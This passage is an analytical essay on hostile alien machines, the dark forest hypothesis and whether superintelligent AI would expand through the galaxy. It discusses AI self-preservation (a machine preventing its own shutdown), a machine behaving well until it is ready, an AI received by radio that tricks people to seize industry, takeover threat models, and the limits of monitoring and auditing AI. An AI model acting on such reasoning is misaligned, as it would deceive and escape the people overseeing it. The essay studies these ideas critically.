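Game theorists solve such games by working backwards from the last move. In the first game, aliens who hear a broadcast gain by striking and get nothing from replying, so they strike. Earth can foresee this, so it should stay silent. In the second, Earth would gain by striking if the aliens left it alone, so the aliens strike first. Naudé quotes Yasser's conclusion that "if a civilization can destroy another, it will."

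These results follow from payoffs that are hard to defend. Contact is worth nothing to either side, so no amount of trade or knowledge could justify a broadcast. Destroying the other side is worth something even if it would never have attacked. Naudé explains the aliens' gain as the value of averting a possible attack from Earth, but the second game already includes that attack as a separate move, so his explanation counts the same threat twice. If we remove the gain on both sides and add a small penalty for striking, neither side has a reason to strike. The argument works only if at least one side expects to benefit from destroying a harmless neighbour, or fears that the other does.

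Naudé also argues that civilisations are under pressure to colonise the galaxy, because each planet's resources are finite and natural selection may favour civilisations that expand. He cites Nick Bostrom's moral argument that every century of delay in colonising our supercluster of galaxies loses about 10³⁸ potential human lives. A civilisation that stays at home also risks losing nearby resources to an aggressive rival. An alien superintelligence might therefore want to take the Earth before humans spread beyond it.

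The two arguments are hard to reconcile, because expansion is hard to hide unless the machines are small and use little power, and a civilisation that hides completely can't take much territory. Both also apply only if a civilisation has neighbours. Naudé thinks humanity is almost certainly not alone because there are so many planets, but Sandberg, Drexler and Ord reject this kind of reasoning.

Naudé himself warns that both arguments may project human habits onto machines. He cites Joseph Gale and colleagues, who suggest that superintelligences might not see one another as threats or resources, and might prefer to cooperate or keep apart. Michael Lampton has suggested that they could learn all they want about the galaxy by remote sensing, without conquering anything.

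### When a strike pays

In Naudé's games a strike costs nothing, always succeeds and never brings a reprisal. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability s and costs c. Success brings a gain G, and failure brings a reprisal that costs the attacker R. Striking is better than doing nothing only if

s × G > c + (1 − s) × R,

or, rearranged, if s > (c + R)/(G + R).

With certain success (s = 1) and no cost (c = 0), as in Naudé's games, the condition always holds. With a gain of 10, a cost of 1 and a reprisal loss of 100, s must exceed 101/110, or about 0.92. If the reprisal loss is 1,000, s must exceed 0.99. If the target can't retaliate, s only has to exceed 0.1.

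These numbers are only examples, but the inequality becomes simple if the attacker cares only about its survival and a failed strike would lead to its destruction. Ignoring the resources needed for the weapon, it should strike only if the chance of failure is smaller than the chance that the target, if left alone, would eventually destroy it. An attacker that sees a 10 percent chance of being destroyed this way must be more than 90 percent sure of success.

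Uncertainty therefore supports both sides of the dark forest argument. A civilisation has reason to fear a neighbour whose intentions it doesn't know, but it also has reason not to attack if it doesn't know how strong that neighbour is.

### Lessons from the Cold War

*MAD with Aliens?* (Korhonen 2013) compares interstellar attack with nuclear war. In 1954 a US military study group briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to start a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten America. The group's reasoning, that if war was bound to come it was better to fight early, resembled the dark forest argument. But the Soviet Union had had nuclear weapons since 1949, so the United States could not be sure that a first strike would prevent retaliation.

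An interstellar attacker would have outdated information about its target. Korhonen calculates that a million civilisations spread evenly through the galaxy would be about 200 light-years apart. A weapon travelling at nearly the speed of light would then arrive at least 400 years after the target gave off the light that led to its discovery. With 100,000 civilisations, the delay would be almost 900 years. In that time the target could build weapons, settle other worlds or find allies.

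The target might also be an advanced civilisation imitating the signals of a primitive one to lure hostile neighbours into revealing themselves. An advanced civilisation might even look primitive by accident. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century captain who sees the sails at a modern seaside resort and concludes that his war galleon has nothing to fear.

Any survivors of an attack could rebuild. Korhonen writes that 5,000 people, increasing by 1 percent a year, could become seven billion in little more than 700 years. At that rate it would actually take about 1,400 years, and 700 years would require growth of about 2 percent. Either period is short for an attacker planning for millions of years.

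He argues that an attacker avoids reprisal only if four conditions hold: it has identified every important target, it has hit them all hard enough, it has permanently ended the victim's ability to retaliate, and no other civilisation responds. If the attacker is 95 percent sure of each, the chance of avoiding a reprisal is 0.95⁴, or 81.5 percent, which leaves an 18.5 percent chance of one. At 90 percent each, the chance of a reprisal rises to 34 percent. To reach the 0.92 in the earlier example, the attacker would have to be about 98 percent sure of each.

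The 18.5 percent chance of punishment is probably too high for attackers who are that confident. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the conditions are independent, but a vastly superior attacker would tend to meet all of them together. If the failures always coincided, the chance of escaping punishment would be 95 percent, and the strike would be worthwhile. Survivors might also never find out who attacked them, or might decide that hiding was safer than revenge.

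Korhonen's best argument is that anyone with a reason to attack also has a reason to hesitate. Destroying a target that could never harm the attacker brings no security, and a target that could harm the attacker may retaliate. The obvious objection is the dark forest's second premise, that a target could be helpless now and dangerous in a thousand years. Korhonen replies that the weapon would take so long to arrive that the target may no longer be helpless by then. This reply holds for an attacker 200 light-years away, but not for machines already in the target's planetary system.

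Deterrence also protects some minds better than others. A machine civilisation with copies around a thousand stars would be very hard to wipe out, so its rivals would have good reason to leave it alone. Humanity lives on one planet and has no interstellar weapons, so its R in the inequality is close to zero. Berserkers would be hard to deter because they would be spread over many systems, with no home planet to threaten, and their makers might be long dead. So even if machine civilisations deterred one another, biological intelligence could still be exposed to attack.

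### Why Earth is still here

Turchin and Denkenberger point out that the Earth's oxygen has shown for at least hundreds of millions of years that the planet has life. During nearly all of that time, nothing on Earth could have resisted an attack. Berserkers with the goal of preventing future rivals could have sterilised the planet with few resources and little risk, yet life continued. *Hunters in the dark*, a conference poster by Sandberg and Armstrong (2013), analysed deadly probes with game theory. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, it concluded that the scenario was unlikely, because we still exist and nobody has seen probes fighting one another.

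Apart from the selection effect in any argument from our own survival, the main weakness of this evidence is that attackers might react only to technology. If radio broadcasts from about 1900 were the trigger, even a weapon travelling at the speed of light could have reached us by now only from within about 63 light-years. Barlow's count of 15,000 stars within 100 light-years implies fewer than 4,000 stars in that range, so our survival so far is weak evidence about whether anyone attacks young technological civilisations.

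Dormant machines in the Solar System might be waiting for humans to cross a more advanced technological threshold. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that hidden machines protecting their territory would have to stop humans from creating self-improving AI. Korhonen thinks that hostile civilisations with sentinels around most stars would be foolish to wait for their victims to develop technology. That is a good objection if these civilisations want only security, but if they also want to preserve or study life, they might accept the risk of waiting, provided they were confident they could act in time.

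### Unseen third parties

Most game-theoretic analyses assume that the players know who else is playing. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examined sixteen analyses of whether to strike a newly discovered neighbour and found that ten make this assumption throughout. In reality, no civilisation could be sure that it had found everyone nearby. An unseen party might punish an attacker, help a peaceful civilisation or itself destroy the neighbour.

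Dam divides time into steps, each long enough for a nearby civilisation to reply, and counts how many steps a civilisation can expect to survive. Suppose the neighbour is known to be hostile, the civilisation survives each step with probability 0.9 if nobody attacks, a strike destroys the neighbour with probability 0.9, and each of the neighbour's attacks succeeds with probability 0.99. Over three steps, a civilisation that strikes will on average still exist at the start of 2.63 of them, compared with 1.91 for one that does nothing, so striking is clearly better if nobody else is watching.

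Now suppose that an unseen party acts with probability w. Dam proves that striking remains better, whatever that party might do, only if

w ≤ m / (m + a(n − 1)),

where m is the advantage of striking when nobody else acts, a is the chance of surviving a step without an attack, and n is the number of steps after the first. Here m is 0.722, a is 0.9 and n is 2, so the limit is 0.445. With six later steps it is 0.398, and with 200 it is only 0.039. For every possible course of action the limit is below one half, except when a civilisation knows that all its other options would destroy it.

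This result strongly undercuts the claim that two-player reasoning proves a strike to be best, but it doesn't show that striking is wrong. The limit allows for the worst possible behaviour by unseen parties, so someone with definite views about them could still favour a strike above the limit. Cooperation has the same kind of limit, which is 0.459 in one of Dam's examples. The very low figure for 200 steps also depends on unseen helpers who can make a civilisation almost certain to survive.

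Third parties can make striking safer than doing nothing. In one of Dam's examples, a strike reveals the striker to a weak enemy, which attacks first with about a 10 percent chance of success. That attack makes the striker slightly less likely to survive until a much stronger enemy can act, which is just enough for the stronger enemy to use its only attack elsewhere. On average, the striker is still there at the start of 4.87 of the seven steps, compared with 1.97 if it does nothing.

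According to Dam, Karim Jebari and Niklas Olsson-Yaouzis argued in 2018 that poor communication could lead two civilisations into a "Hobbesian trap", in which each attacks because it fears the other. In 2024 Jebari and Andrea Asker replied that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that there were many more and that something was preventing them from attacking, but they left open what this might be.

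Navarro and Pereau's 2026 model, which Dam also cites, treats the strike as a volunteer's dilemma. If several hunters would benefit from a target's destruction, each would prefer that another carry out the attack. Suppose each hunter gains 10 if the target is destroyed, and the attacker loses 1 by striking. In the standard version of this game, the chance that nobody strikes is 1 percent with two hunters and approaches 10 percent as the number of hunters grows. Free-riding therefore helps the target only a little when the attacker has little to lose. If the risk of exposure raised the attacker's loss to 5, the chance that nobody strikes would approach 50 percent with many hunters.

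### Attack and defence in space

Any fast starship can be a weapon. Korhonen calculates that a one-tonne object hits with the energy of 0.1 gigatons of TNT at 10% of the speed of light, 3.3 gigatons at 50%, and 131 gigatons at 99%, which is about 20 times his estimate for all the world's nuclear weapons. He also estimates that a telescope like Hubble would detect an early type of interstellar probe, approaching at 12% of the speed of light, only 12 to 24 hours before impact, leaving humanity today with almost no defence.

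A mature machine civilisation could defend itself much better, especially against an attacker in another galaxy. A laser beam gives no warning, but the attacker has to aim it using old information. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away, so a beam fired from there would arrive 5 million years after the light used to aim it left the target. A space habitat that had changed its speed by one metre per second at the start of that period could be 1,000 times the Earth–Sun distance from its predicted position.

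A projectile can correct its aim on the way, but it travels more slowly than light, and the defenders only have to deflect it. If it is travelling at 0.9c and is a light-year from an Earth-sized target, a sideways push of 0.2 metres per second is enough to make it miss. It could steer back, but it would run out of fuel long before the defenders ran out of starlight. An invasion fleet would have to slow down, with its exhaust pointing towards the defenders, and then build an industry in territory they already controlled. On this view, an attacker would usually use more resources than it could hope to gain.

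*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* presents the opposing case. A self-replicating probe doesn't need to bring much energy, because it can build weapons from the target galaxy's material. Defenders would have to watch the whole galaxy and its halo, a sphere 300,000 light-years across, and a single probe that got through could start the invasion again. If an attacker sends a million probes and the defenders have a 99.9999 percent chance of stopping each one, there is still a 63 percent chance that at least one gets through.

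A probe that gets through could still be stopped before it multiplies. Freitas's design needs about 500 years to build its first copy, and defenders who occupied the whole galaxy would have that long to find it. If the galaxy's only civilisation lived on one planet, the probe could multiply undisturbed. The defenders' chances therefore depend on how widely they have spread before the attack.

Reliability is another problem for the attacker. At the error rate the essay assumes, cosmic rays would cause about eight trillion bit flips in a one-trillion-bit memory during a 25-million-year flight, so the probe would have to repair its memory constantly. A mutant that kept copying itself but stopped sterilising planets would also spread faster than a berserker that still sterilised them, because sterilising takes time and material.

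The essay is wrong to dismiss lasers between galaxies. It claims that a beam from an array one kilometre wide would spread to about three light-years after travelling from Andromeda. At the essay's wavelength of one micrometre, the correct width is about 200 times the Earth–Sun distance, a thousand times narrower. With the power the essay assumes, the target would receive about 60 million times as much energy per square metre as the Earth gets from the Sun, rather than the essay's figure of 67 times. Outdated aiming information would therefore protect a target much more than the spreading of the beam, but only if the target can move unpredictably, unlike a planet, which follows the same orbit for millions of years.

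Attackers also do better at shorter range. From 200 light-years away, the aiming information would be only 400 years old, and the habitat in the example would have moved less than a tenth of the Earth–Sun distance. Defence may be strong between two galaxies full of machines, but that is little reassurance for biological intelligence on a single world.

### A hostile program sent by radio

An attacker may not need to travel. In *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec described how people might download an AI from space that destroyed them and used their planet to send out more copies of itself. Turchin develops this into a step-by-step scenario in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* (the search for extraterrestrial intelligence).

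The attack begins with an obviously artificial beacon, such as a star with a Dyson swarm, that attracts astronomers' attention. A weaker transmitter nearby sends a repeating stream of binary data. The recipients learn a language and the symbols for electronic parts from simple pictures in the data, then use them to understand the design of a basic computer. The data ends with a program for that computer. Nobody would have to build the machine, because an ordinary computer could simulate it.

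The message must also give its recipients a reason to run the program, so the senders might promise cures, cheap energy, power over rivals, protection from an invented enemy or access to a galactic internet. If several countries received the message, each might run the program for fear that another would do so first. Once running, the AI would trick or pay people to help it gain control of industry, then turn the Solar System's material into a new transmitter.

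Turchin cites an estimate by the physicist Richard Carrigan that a human mind amounts to roughly a gigabyte of data. Sending that much at 100 bits a second would take about two and a half years. One of the scenario's main uncertainties is how small a program could be and still learn to outwit people.

Turchin also argues that most messages would be dangerous. Humanity uses about one part in 100 million of its resources for deliberate messages to aliens, whereas an infected civilisation would use most of its energy to send copies. He estimates that it would transmit ten million times as much as a healthy one, so one infected civilisation among ten million healthy ones would produce about half of all signals. This is a good reason to distrust any message we receive, but it assumes that the attack has worked at least once and that healthy civilisations never broadcast much more than we do.

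Carrigan had earlier suggested that a signal might infect computers directly. Programmers objected that computers keep data separate from programs, and that aliens couldn't guess the details of human programming languages. Turchin accepts that direct infection is implausible, so his version relies on human help. Seth Shostak, a leading SETI astronomer, told Turchin that he knew of the risk but did not consider it serious.

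Fast travel would remove most of the advantage of sending a program. From 100 million light-years away, a message arrives 100 million years before a ship travelling at half the speed of light, but only about a million years before one travelling at 99% of light speed. The strategy also needs a steady supply of civilisations that have computers but no advanced AI, a stage that Turchin thinks may last only decades. He adds that most of these civilisations would have to die out before becoming senders, since otherwise physical expansion would reach their neighbours first. He concludes that the necessary combinations of conditions are not very likely, and that the risk deserves attention mainly because it could lead to extinction.

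Turchin wants astronomers to keep the source of any message secret, avoid running programs or building devices from it, and jam dangerous signals. He would prefer to postpone SETI until humans have their own superintelligence, though he doubts anyone will agree to this. He also describes a case for running an alien AI received in a message. If humanity had only a 1 percent chance of survival and the AI had a 50 percent chance of saving it, running the AI would improve the odds fiftyfold. But a hostile sender would want us to believe we were in that position.

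### Whether to broadcast

The philosopher Susan Schneider argued in Nautilus in 2016 that an alien superintelligence could be more dangerous than biological aliens, because it might be far cleverer and more durable, and its goals might conflict with those of living things. She considers it reckless to send strong signals to other stars until we are confident that superintelligent AI is not a threat. She writes that a truly advanced civilisation would probably have no interest in us, but that one hostile civilisation among millions could be catastrophic.

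Korhonen thinks sending messages is a fairly low risk, since a paranoid civilisation would have to consider that a message might be a trap. He worries more about launching starships, because others could see them as weapons. Supporters of messaging add that our radio and radar are already detectable. Schneider replies that these signals are weak and soon fade into the background noise, so a powerful deliberate message could still make a difference. But a nearby civilisation with good telescopes would know about our atmosphere even if we stayed silent.

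### Whether to speed up AI

Naudé concludes that humanity should develop AI faster, because only a superintelligence could detect alien machines and defend us against them. He also recommends continued economic growth, more research on the Fermi paradox and, perhaps, radio silence. He thinks an alien machine may eventually destroy humanity if we don't have advanced AI, which would give us at least a small chance of survival.

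Naudé acknowledges that nobody has solved how to align AI with human interests, so under his plan we would accept a danger on Earth to reduce one from space. Turchin and Denkenberger put the chance of an alien arrival in this century at about 1 in 40 million. Suppose that taking an extra century to develop AI exposed us to all of that risk but made a takeover by misaligned machines one percentage point less likely. The delay would reduce the risk of a takeover by 400,000 times as much as it increased the risk from aliens. If alien arrivals happen at random times, this is a strong argument for going slowly.

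Their estimate doesn't cover an attack triggered by our own technology, which would not come at a random time. Even so, a hunter 200 light-years away could not reach us in response to our first radio signals before about 2300, which leaves time for more careful work on AI. If hidden machines are waiting to stop self-improving AI, building it sooner would also bring the attack forward. Naudé repeats a warning by Seth Baum and colleagues that humanity should avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilisation, which is hard to reconcile with his advice to keep growing until we can expand into the galaxy.

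Ben Goertzel has considered the opposite policy, a limited "AI nanny" that would delay superintelligence until people understood it better. Naudé quotes him admitting that nobody knows how to build one. But people could also slow AI development without one.

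## Arguments from artificial intelligence: whether it would expand

Game theory can show what a machine should do once we know its goals. Several writers on artificial intelligence argue that the specific goals hardly matter, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter, more energy and fewer opponents. If they are right, a superintelligence would expand regardless of what its makers built it to do, and it could displace biological intelligence without being hostile to it.

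### Why almost any goal could lead to the stars

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. He expected that any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system would improve itself, stop others from changing its goal, protect itself from damage and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and wrote that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

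The drives don't require emotions. Bostrom's paperclip machine would predict that switching it off would lead to fewer paperclips, so it would have a reason to prevent this even without a fear of death.

In 2012 Bostrom split the argument into two claims. The first is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. The second is that many different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as surviving and acquiring resources. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add that engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI system until its behaviour scores well in training, rather than writing its goals into it, so it may end up pursuing something nobody chose. They conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill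 everyone, because humans could interfere with it and are using resources it could use itself.

Olson extends this reasoning to other galaxies. Once a civilisation has reached the limits of technology at home, it can become more capable only by controlling more matter. It might want to build a brain a billion light-years across, for example. To begin expanding, it would need only one self-replicating probe with good enough instructions. Olson also describes an accident in which someone switches on a self-improving AI with a crude goal, such as "maximize performance", and too few safeguards. The AI then has no reason to stop expanding at the edge of its planet, star system or galaxy.

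He adds that expanders have a reason to hurry, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. But they would lose very little by waiting. Light that leaves today can reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light-years away, and this limit shrinks by one light-year a year. The reachable volume therefore falls by about one part in 5.5 billion a year. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that their fastest probes could reach about 4 billion galaxies, and a machine would lose fewer than one of these for each year it waited. It could cooperate with its makers for a century while it prepared and lose very little, so a period of good behaviour would not prove much about its goals.

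An AI that remained loyal to its makers might also expand. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* describes a hypothetical AI instructed to maximise humanity's chance of survival. Spreading copies of itself to more places would further that goal, just as it would further the goal of making paperclips, so such an AI could endanger minds on other worlds without displacing its makers.

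### Goals that have an end

The argument works best for goals that more resources always help to achieve. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the counterexamples of using as few resources as possible and being as unintelligent as possible. Few people would build a machine for either purpose, but ordinary tasks also have limits. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from many separate services, each doing a bounded task with a fixed budget, without building one agent with a long-term goal of its own.

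Limiting the task may not be enough to keep a machine from expanding. Suppose a machine has to make a million paperclips and can never be certain that it has counted correctly. If each new check halves the remaining chance of an error, one more check always helps a little, and a machine with no penalty for using resources will never stop. If each check carries a penalty of a billionth of the task's value, the machine stops after 29 checks. A tiny penalty is enough in this example, but it has to cover everything the machine might use, including whatever it persuades others to use on its behalf. Writing such a goal on paper is also much easier than confirming that a trained system has it, which is the main worry of Yudkowsky and Soares.

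Some critics reject the idea that AI would pursue goals single-mindedly. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, takes Omohundro to mean that existing kinds of AI pursue goals as if the end always justified the means. This overstates his claim, which concerns sufficiently advanced systems and allows for designs that counteract the drives. But the critics have a point, because the argument assumes that advanced AI will pursue its goals consistently. A machine with many conflicting inclinations, as humans have, might never devote a galaxy to any of them. However, customers want AI that finishes long tasks despite obstacles, which gives developers a commercial reason to make it more consistent.

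The astronomer Jeff Hester (2016), in *Waiting for Skynet*, points out that human curiosity evolved because it helped our ancestors to see what was over the next hill. Machines have a different origin, and he thinks we can't tell what they would want to do with their existence. He still expects the machines that reproduce most to fill the galaxy, and notes that computer viruses spread without wanting anything. One irresponsible builder could release something similar that ran on raw materials. As with Hart's civilisations, one machine with unlimited goals could expand even if nearly all the others had limited goals.

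### Whether a machine would spare its makers

Even a machine with an open-ended goal might leave the Earth alone. The planet receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine that cared even slightly about humans could spare the Earth and lose almost none of that light. Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay that billionaires do not give strangers a billionth of their fortunes merely because they wouldn't miss it. He is right that a machine would need a reason to make even a small sacrifice. The outcome depends on whether training leaves the machine with any concern for people, which neither side can yet measure in a superintelligence.

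The concern would also have to cover more than the Earth's sunlight. Suppose a Dyson swarm surrounded both the Sun and the Earth, let the usual sunlight through to the planet, and radiated heat from its inner side at 300 kelvin. The Earth would then absorb about 240 watts per square metre from the Sun and another 460 from the swarm. To radiate that much back, it would have to warm to about 60 °C, even without a greenhouse effect. The builders could avoid this by sending their waste heat outwards, but they would have to care enough to design the swarm that way.

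### A decisive lead

A machine could displace its makers by force only if it were far ahead of them and of every other machine on their side. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson argued that one project was unlikely to overtake the rest of the world, because advances come from many places and soon spread. A lead of a given length confers a larger advantage when everyone is growing faster. If equipment doubles every T years, a project that is L years ahead has 2^(L/T) times as much equipment as its rivals. The world economy doubles in roughly 23 years, and at that rate a five-year lead gives a project about 16 percent more equipment. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury implies a doubling time of eight or nine months, at which the same lead would give it more than 100 times as much.

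Hanson's reply is therefore convincing for an economy like ours, but less so for machines that can already multiply their own factories. Competition also gives humans limited protection, since many rival systems might keep one another in check and still divide up the resources that people need. Hanson's own argument about colonists implies that competition favours whoever expands. A world of rival machines is thus more likely to send something to other stars than a world with one dominant machine, though it is less likely to suffer a sudden takeover.

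The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect people to stay in charge. They argue that we can control AI that is cleverer than us by restricting its access, monitoring it and auditing its work, and that organisations will adopt it slowly enough for these methods to keep up. This is a serious reply to the claim that machines will take over on Earth, but it is weaker for machines that have left the planet. If a probe 10 light-years away starts to misbehave, its makers find out 10 years later, and their correction takes another 10 years to arrive. People who kept full control could also order an expansion, which would be no safer for anyone living in its path.

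### Garrett's filter

If machines would usually expand, it is odd that we see none. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) proposes that AI ends civilisations before they can settle other planets. AI improves quickly because it depends mostly on computation, whereas settling space requires overcoming energy shortages, material limits and a hostile environment. He thinks superintelligence could be a few decades away and a self-sustaining colony many decades or even centuries away. Until such a colony exists, one disaster could destroy the whole civilisation. Rival groups might give AI control of weapons and start a nuclear war by mistake. Later, a superintelligence might regard its makers as a nuisance that takes up energy and space, and kill them with an engineered virus.

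He estimates that a civilisation can communicate by radio for only 100 to 200 years, and puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate of star formation by a series of fractions to estimate how many civilisations are active in the galaxy. His astronomical terms come to about 0.1 a year. On an optimistic view, the fractions for life, intelligence and technology together come to another 0.1. The number of active civilisations is then

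N = 0.01 × L,

or one or two at a time, which fits the failure of radio searches to find anyone. In an article for The Conversation he shortens the lifetime to less than 100 years, roughly the time from 1960, when humans could first exchange signals between stars, to 2040, his date for superintelligence.

Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) objects that machines could outlive their makers and should then be visible. A reader asks what even one surviving superintelligence would do to the galaxy over a very long time. Garrett himself says that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the galaxy. He takes the absence of any civilisation using the power of a star or a galaxy as further evidence for his filter, but a machine that killed its makers and prospered would be such a civilisation.

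Garrett's proposal can explain an empty sky only if AI destroys both its makers and itself. He describes this outcome in the nuclear war scenario and again in his conclusion, where he writes of the demise of both biological and post-biological civilisations. It is most plausible while machines still depend on people, because a war could destroy the power stations and chip factories before any AI was able to run or rebuild them. A superintelligence that protected itself, as Omohundro expects, would wait until it no longer needed human industry before destroying its makers. The explanation therefore applies mainly to weapons and mistakes involving weaker AI. The engineered virus scenario fits it badly because the virus would leave the machinery intact.

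Garrett's optimistic numbers also require this mutual destruction to be almost perfectly reliable. They imply one new civilisation per century, or 100 million over the galaxy's roughly 10 billion years. For a 50 percent chance that none of them left expanding machines behind, each could have at most a 7 in a billion chance of doing so. If the dangerous period lasted 50 years, a civilisation would have to face a 31 percent chance of total ruin each year. If it lasted 200 years, the figure would be 9 percent a year. The annual risk would have to be higher still if survivors rebuilt and tried again.

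The filter is easier to believe if civilisations are rare. If only ten had ever arisen in the galaxy, and each faced a 5 percent chance of ruin per year for 50 years, the odds that all of them failed would be about even. Garrett notes that biologists favour much smaller fractions than the ones he uses. But those fractions might leave the galaxy empty anyway, so there would be little need for AI as an explanation.

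He calls for strict global regulation of AI, although he doubts it will work. He also calls for a faster move into space, where separate settlements could test AI and learn from one another's failures. A colony would help humanity survive a war or a plague on Earth, but it would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence. Another Centauri Dreams reader remarks that such an AI could reach the colony before the settlers did.

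### Reasons to stay at home

Machines that survived their dangerous early period might still not fill the galaxy. Popov thinks rational AI would see no point in expanding. In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) writes that machines will stop working when their makers die out. Two older proposals are transcension, in which advanced minds turn inward, and aestivation, in which they wait for the universe to cool.

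| Proposal | The makers | The machines | Danger to living minds elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrett's filter, if both perish | Destroyed | Destroyed with them | None |
| Popov's rational AI | Survive | Stay near home | Little |
| Dougan's depopulation | Die out slowly | Stop working | None |
| Transcension | Survive or become machines | Compute in a small space | Little |
| Aestivation | Survive or become machines | Wait | Foreclosure, if they claim resources first |
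| Ivliev's quiet expansion | Survive or leave machines behind | Spread in small numbers | Depends on the machines' goals |

According to Ivliev's summary, Popov argued in a May 2026 article that civilisations become too complex for their members to steer, so they hand more and more strategic decisions to AI, which then drops projects that people wanted for prestige or romance. Rudolf Albrecht made a related suggestion in 1988. He wrote that humans risked becoming passengers in systems they had built, and that the technology needed for space could change the reasons for going there.

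Popov and Omohundro both imagine a rational machine but reach opposite conclusions about expansion because they give it different goals. Rationality only helps a machine choose the means to its goals. An AI that serves a contented population may well decide against expanding across the galaxy, but an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would be irrational not to expand. Popov's argument is therefore plausible for machines that remain loyal to makers with modest wishes, but it has little bearing on misaligned ones.

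The average number of children per woman worldwide fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and Dougan expects it to settle at about 1.35. A stable population needs about 2.1, so each generation would then be about 64 percent as large as the one before, and the population would fall tenfold roughly every 150 years. He forecasts that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, then fall to 2 billion in 2200 and to fewer than 10,000 soon after 3000. He expects other intelligent species to decline in the same way, because they too would control their reproduction and find other things to do with their lives.

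This forecast extends a trend from the past few decades a thousand years into the future and leaves out differences between groups. If a community of one million people grew by 1 percent a year and its children kept its habits, it would number about 145 million after 500 years, many times the whole population that Dougan predicts for that date. He argues that no advanced economy has reversed a falling birth rate, but a small group could keep growing for a long time before it changed the overall trend.

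He then argues that the machines that replace human labour don't colonise the galaxy because they never become conscious, remain tools, and cease to operate when nobody needs them. He treats the empty sky as evidence that machines cannot become conscious. But to expand, a machine needs a goal or an instruction and the means to carry it out. It doesn't need to be conscious, any more than Hester's computer viruses do. A shrinking population would also have good reason to build machines that could maintain themselves without human help, and those machines would be the least likely to stop when the last human dies. The empty sky could equally mean that no other civilisation ever built such machines.

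John Smart made the case for turning inward in 2012, arguing that dense computation is more efficient than territory. Distance slows thought. A signal crosses a computer 10 centimetres wide in a third of a nanosecond, but a mind spread between the Sun and the nearest star would need more than eight years for one question and answer. This is a good reason to keep a single mind compact, but not to refuse resources from elsewhere or do without a backup.

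In 2017, Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed aestivation, in which a civilisation saves its resources until the universe is extremely cold. Because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, they calculated that waiting would allow about 10³⁰ times as much computing. Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied that a computer doesn't have to release its disorder into the cosmic background. The universe today contains plenty of matter that is far from maximum disorder and can absorb one bit for each bit erased. Waiting does not improve that rate, so if they are right, the main reason to wait disappears.

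Aestivation wouldn't be harmless even if the original calculation held. A civilisation that meant to use the galaxy later would want to stop anyone else from using it first, so it might claim the stars before going dormant. Young species could then develop among machines that intended to take the whole galaxy eventually.

### Quiet expansion and its price

Ivliev accepts that rational AI would reject an empire, but asks why it would refuse to make backups. His example is a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about as much as sunlight delivers to one square kilometre near the Earth in nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would provide a probe for each of the 10,000 or so stars within 100 light-years. Ignoring losses at launch, each year's probe would take less than a ten-millionth of the energy humans now use in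 a year.

The probes could carry instruments, archives and repair machinery. They could also carry genomes, embryos and instructions for rebuilding ecosystems, so machine expansion might spread biological life instead of replacing it. Ivliev expects the builders to limit copying and avoid inhabited worlds. Both are assumptions about what the builders value. A hostile machine would also have reasons to be small and quiet.

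He gives a condition for when backups make sense,

pV > c,

where V is the value a civilisation puts on its survival and on preserving its knowledge and biological heritage, p is the chance per billion years of a local disaster that would end or reset it if it had no backup, and c is the cost of the backups as a share of its energy budget. The two sides need a common unit, so suppose V is 1 and stands for everything the civilisation has. If p is 1 percent, pV is 0.01, about 100,000 times the cost of the programme above. Ivliev concludes that a civilisation would refuse only if it faced no risk at all or placed no value on its long-term future, and that it is unlikely that every civilisation would refuse.

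But energy isn't the only cost, and the condition leaves out the risk that distant copies become rivals. Let e be the share of disasters in which the backups would survive and save what matters, r the chance that the copies turn against their makers, and D the damage they would then do. The condition becomes

epV > c + rD.

If rivals could destroy everything, D equals V. Since c is tiny, backups are then worthwhile only if ep is greater than r. If p is 1 percent and e is 90 percent, ep is 0.9 percent, so a 1 percent chance of creating a dangerous rival would outweigh the benefit of the backups, however cheap the probes are.

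A machine has reason to take this risk seriously because its copies would learn different things, repair and perhaps redesign themselves, and wait 200 years for the answer to a question sent from 100 light-years away. Ivliev acknowledges Sagan and Newman's warning that uncontrolled replication is dangerous, and proposes bounded copying, local audits and a right to shut down any outpost. Those safeguards would lower r, but the auditors would be copies too, and an order to shut down an outpost 100 light-years away would take a century to arrive. The amended condition is easier to meet for archives and instruments that cannot copy themselves, since these are very unlikely to become rivals. It is also easier to meet for a civilisation that mainly wants its knowledge to survive, because even a hostile copy would preserve that knowledge.

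This kind of caution would not stop every civilisation. Only those that trusted their copies would expand, so many of the expanders would have underestimated r.

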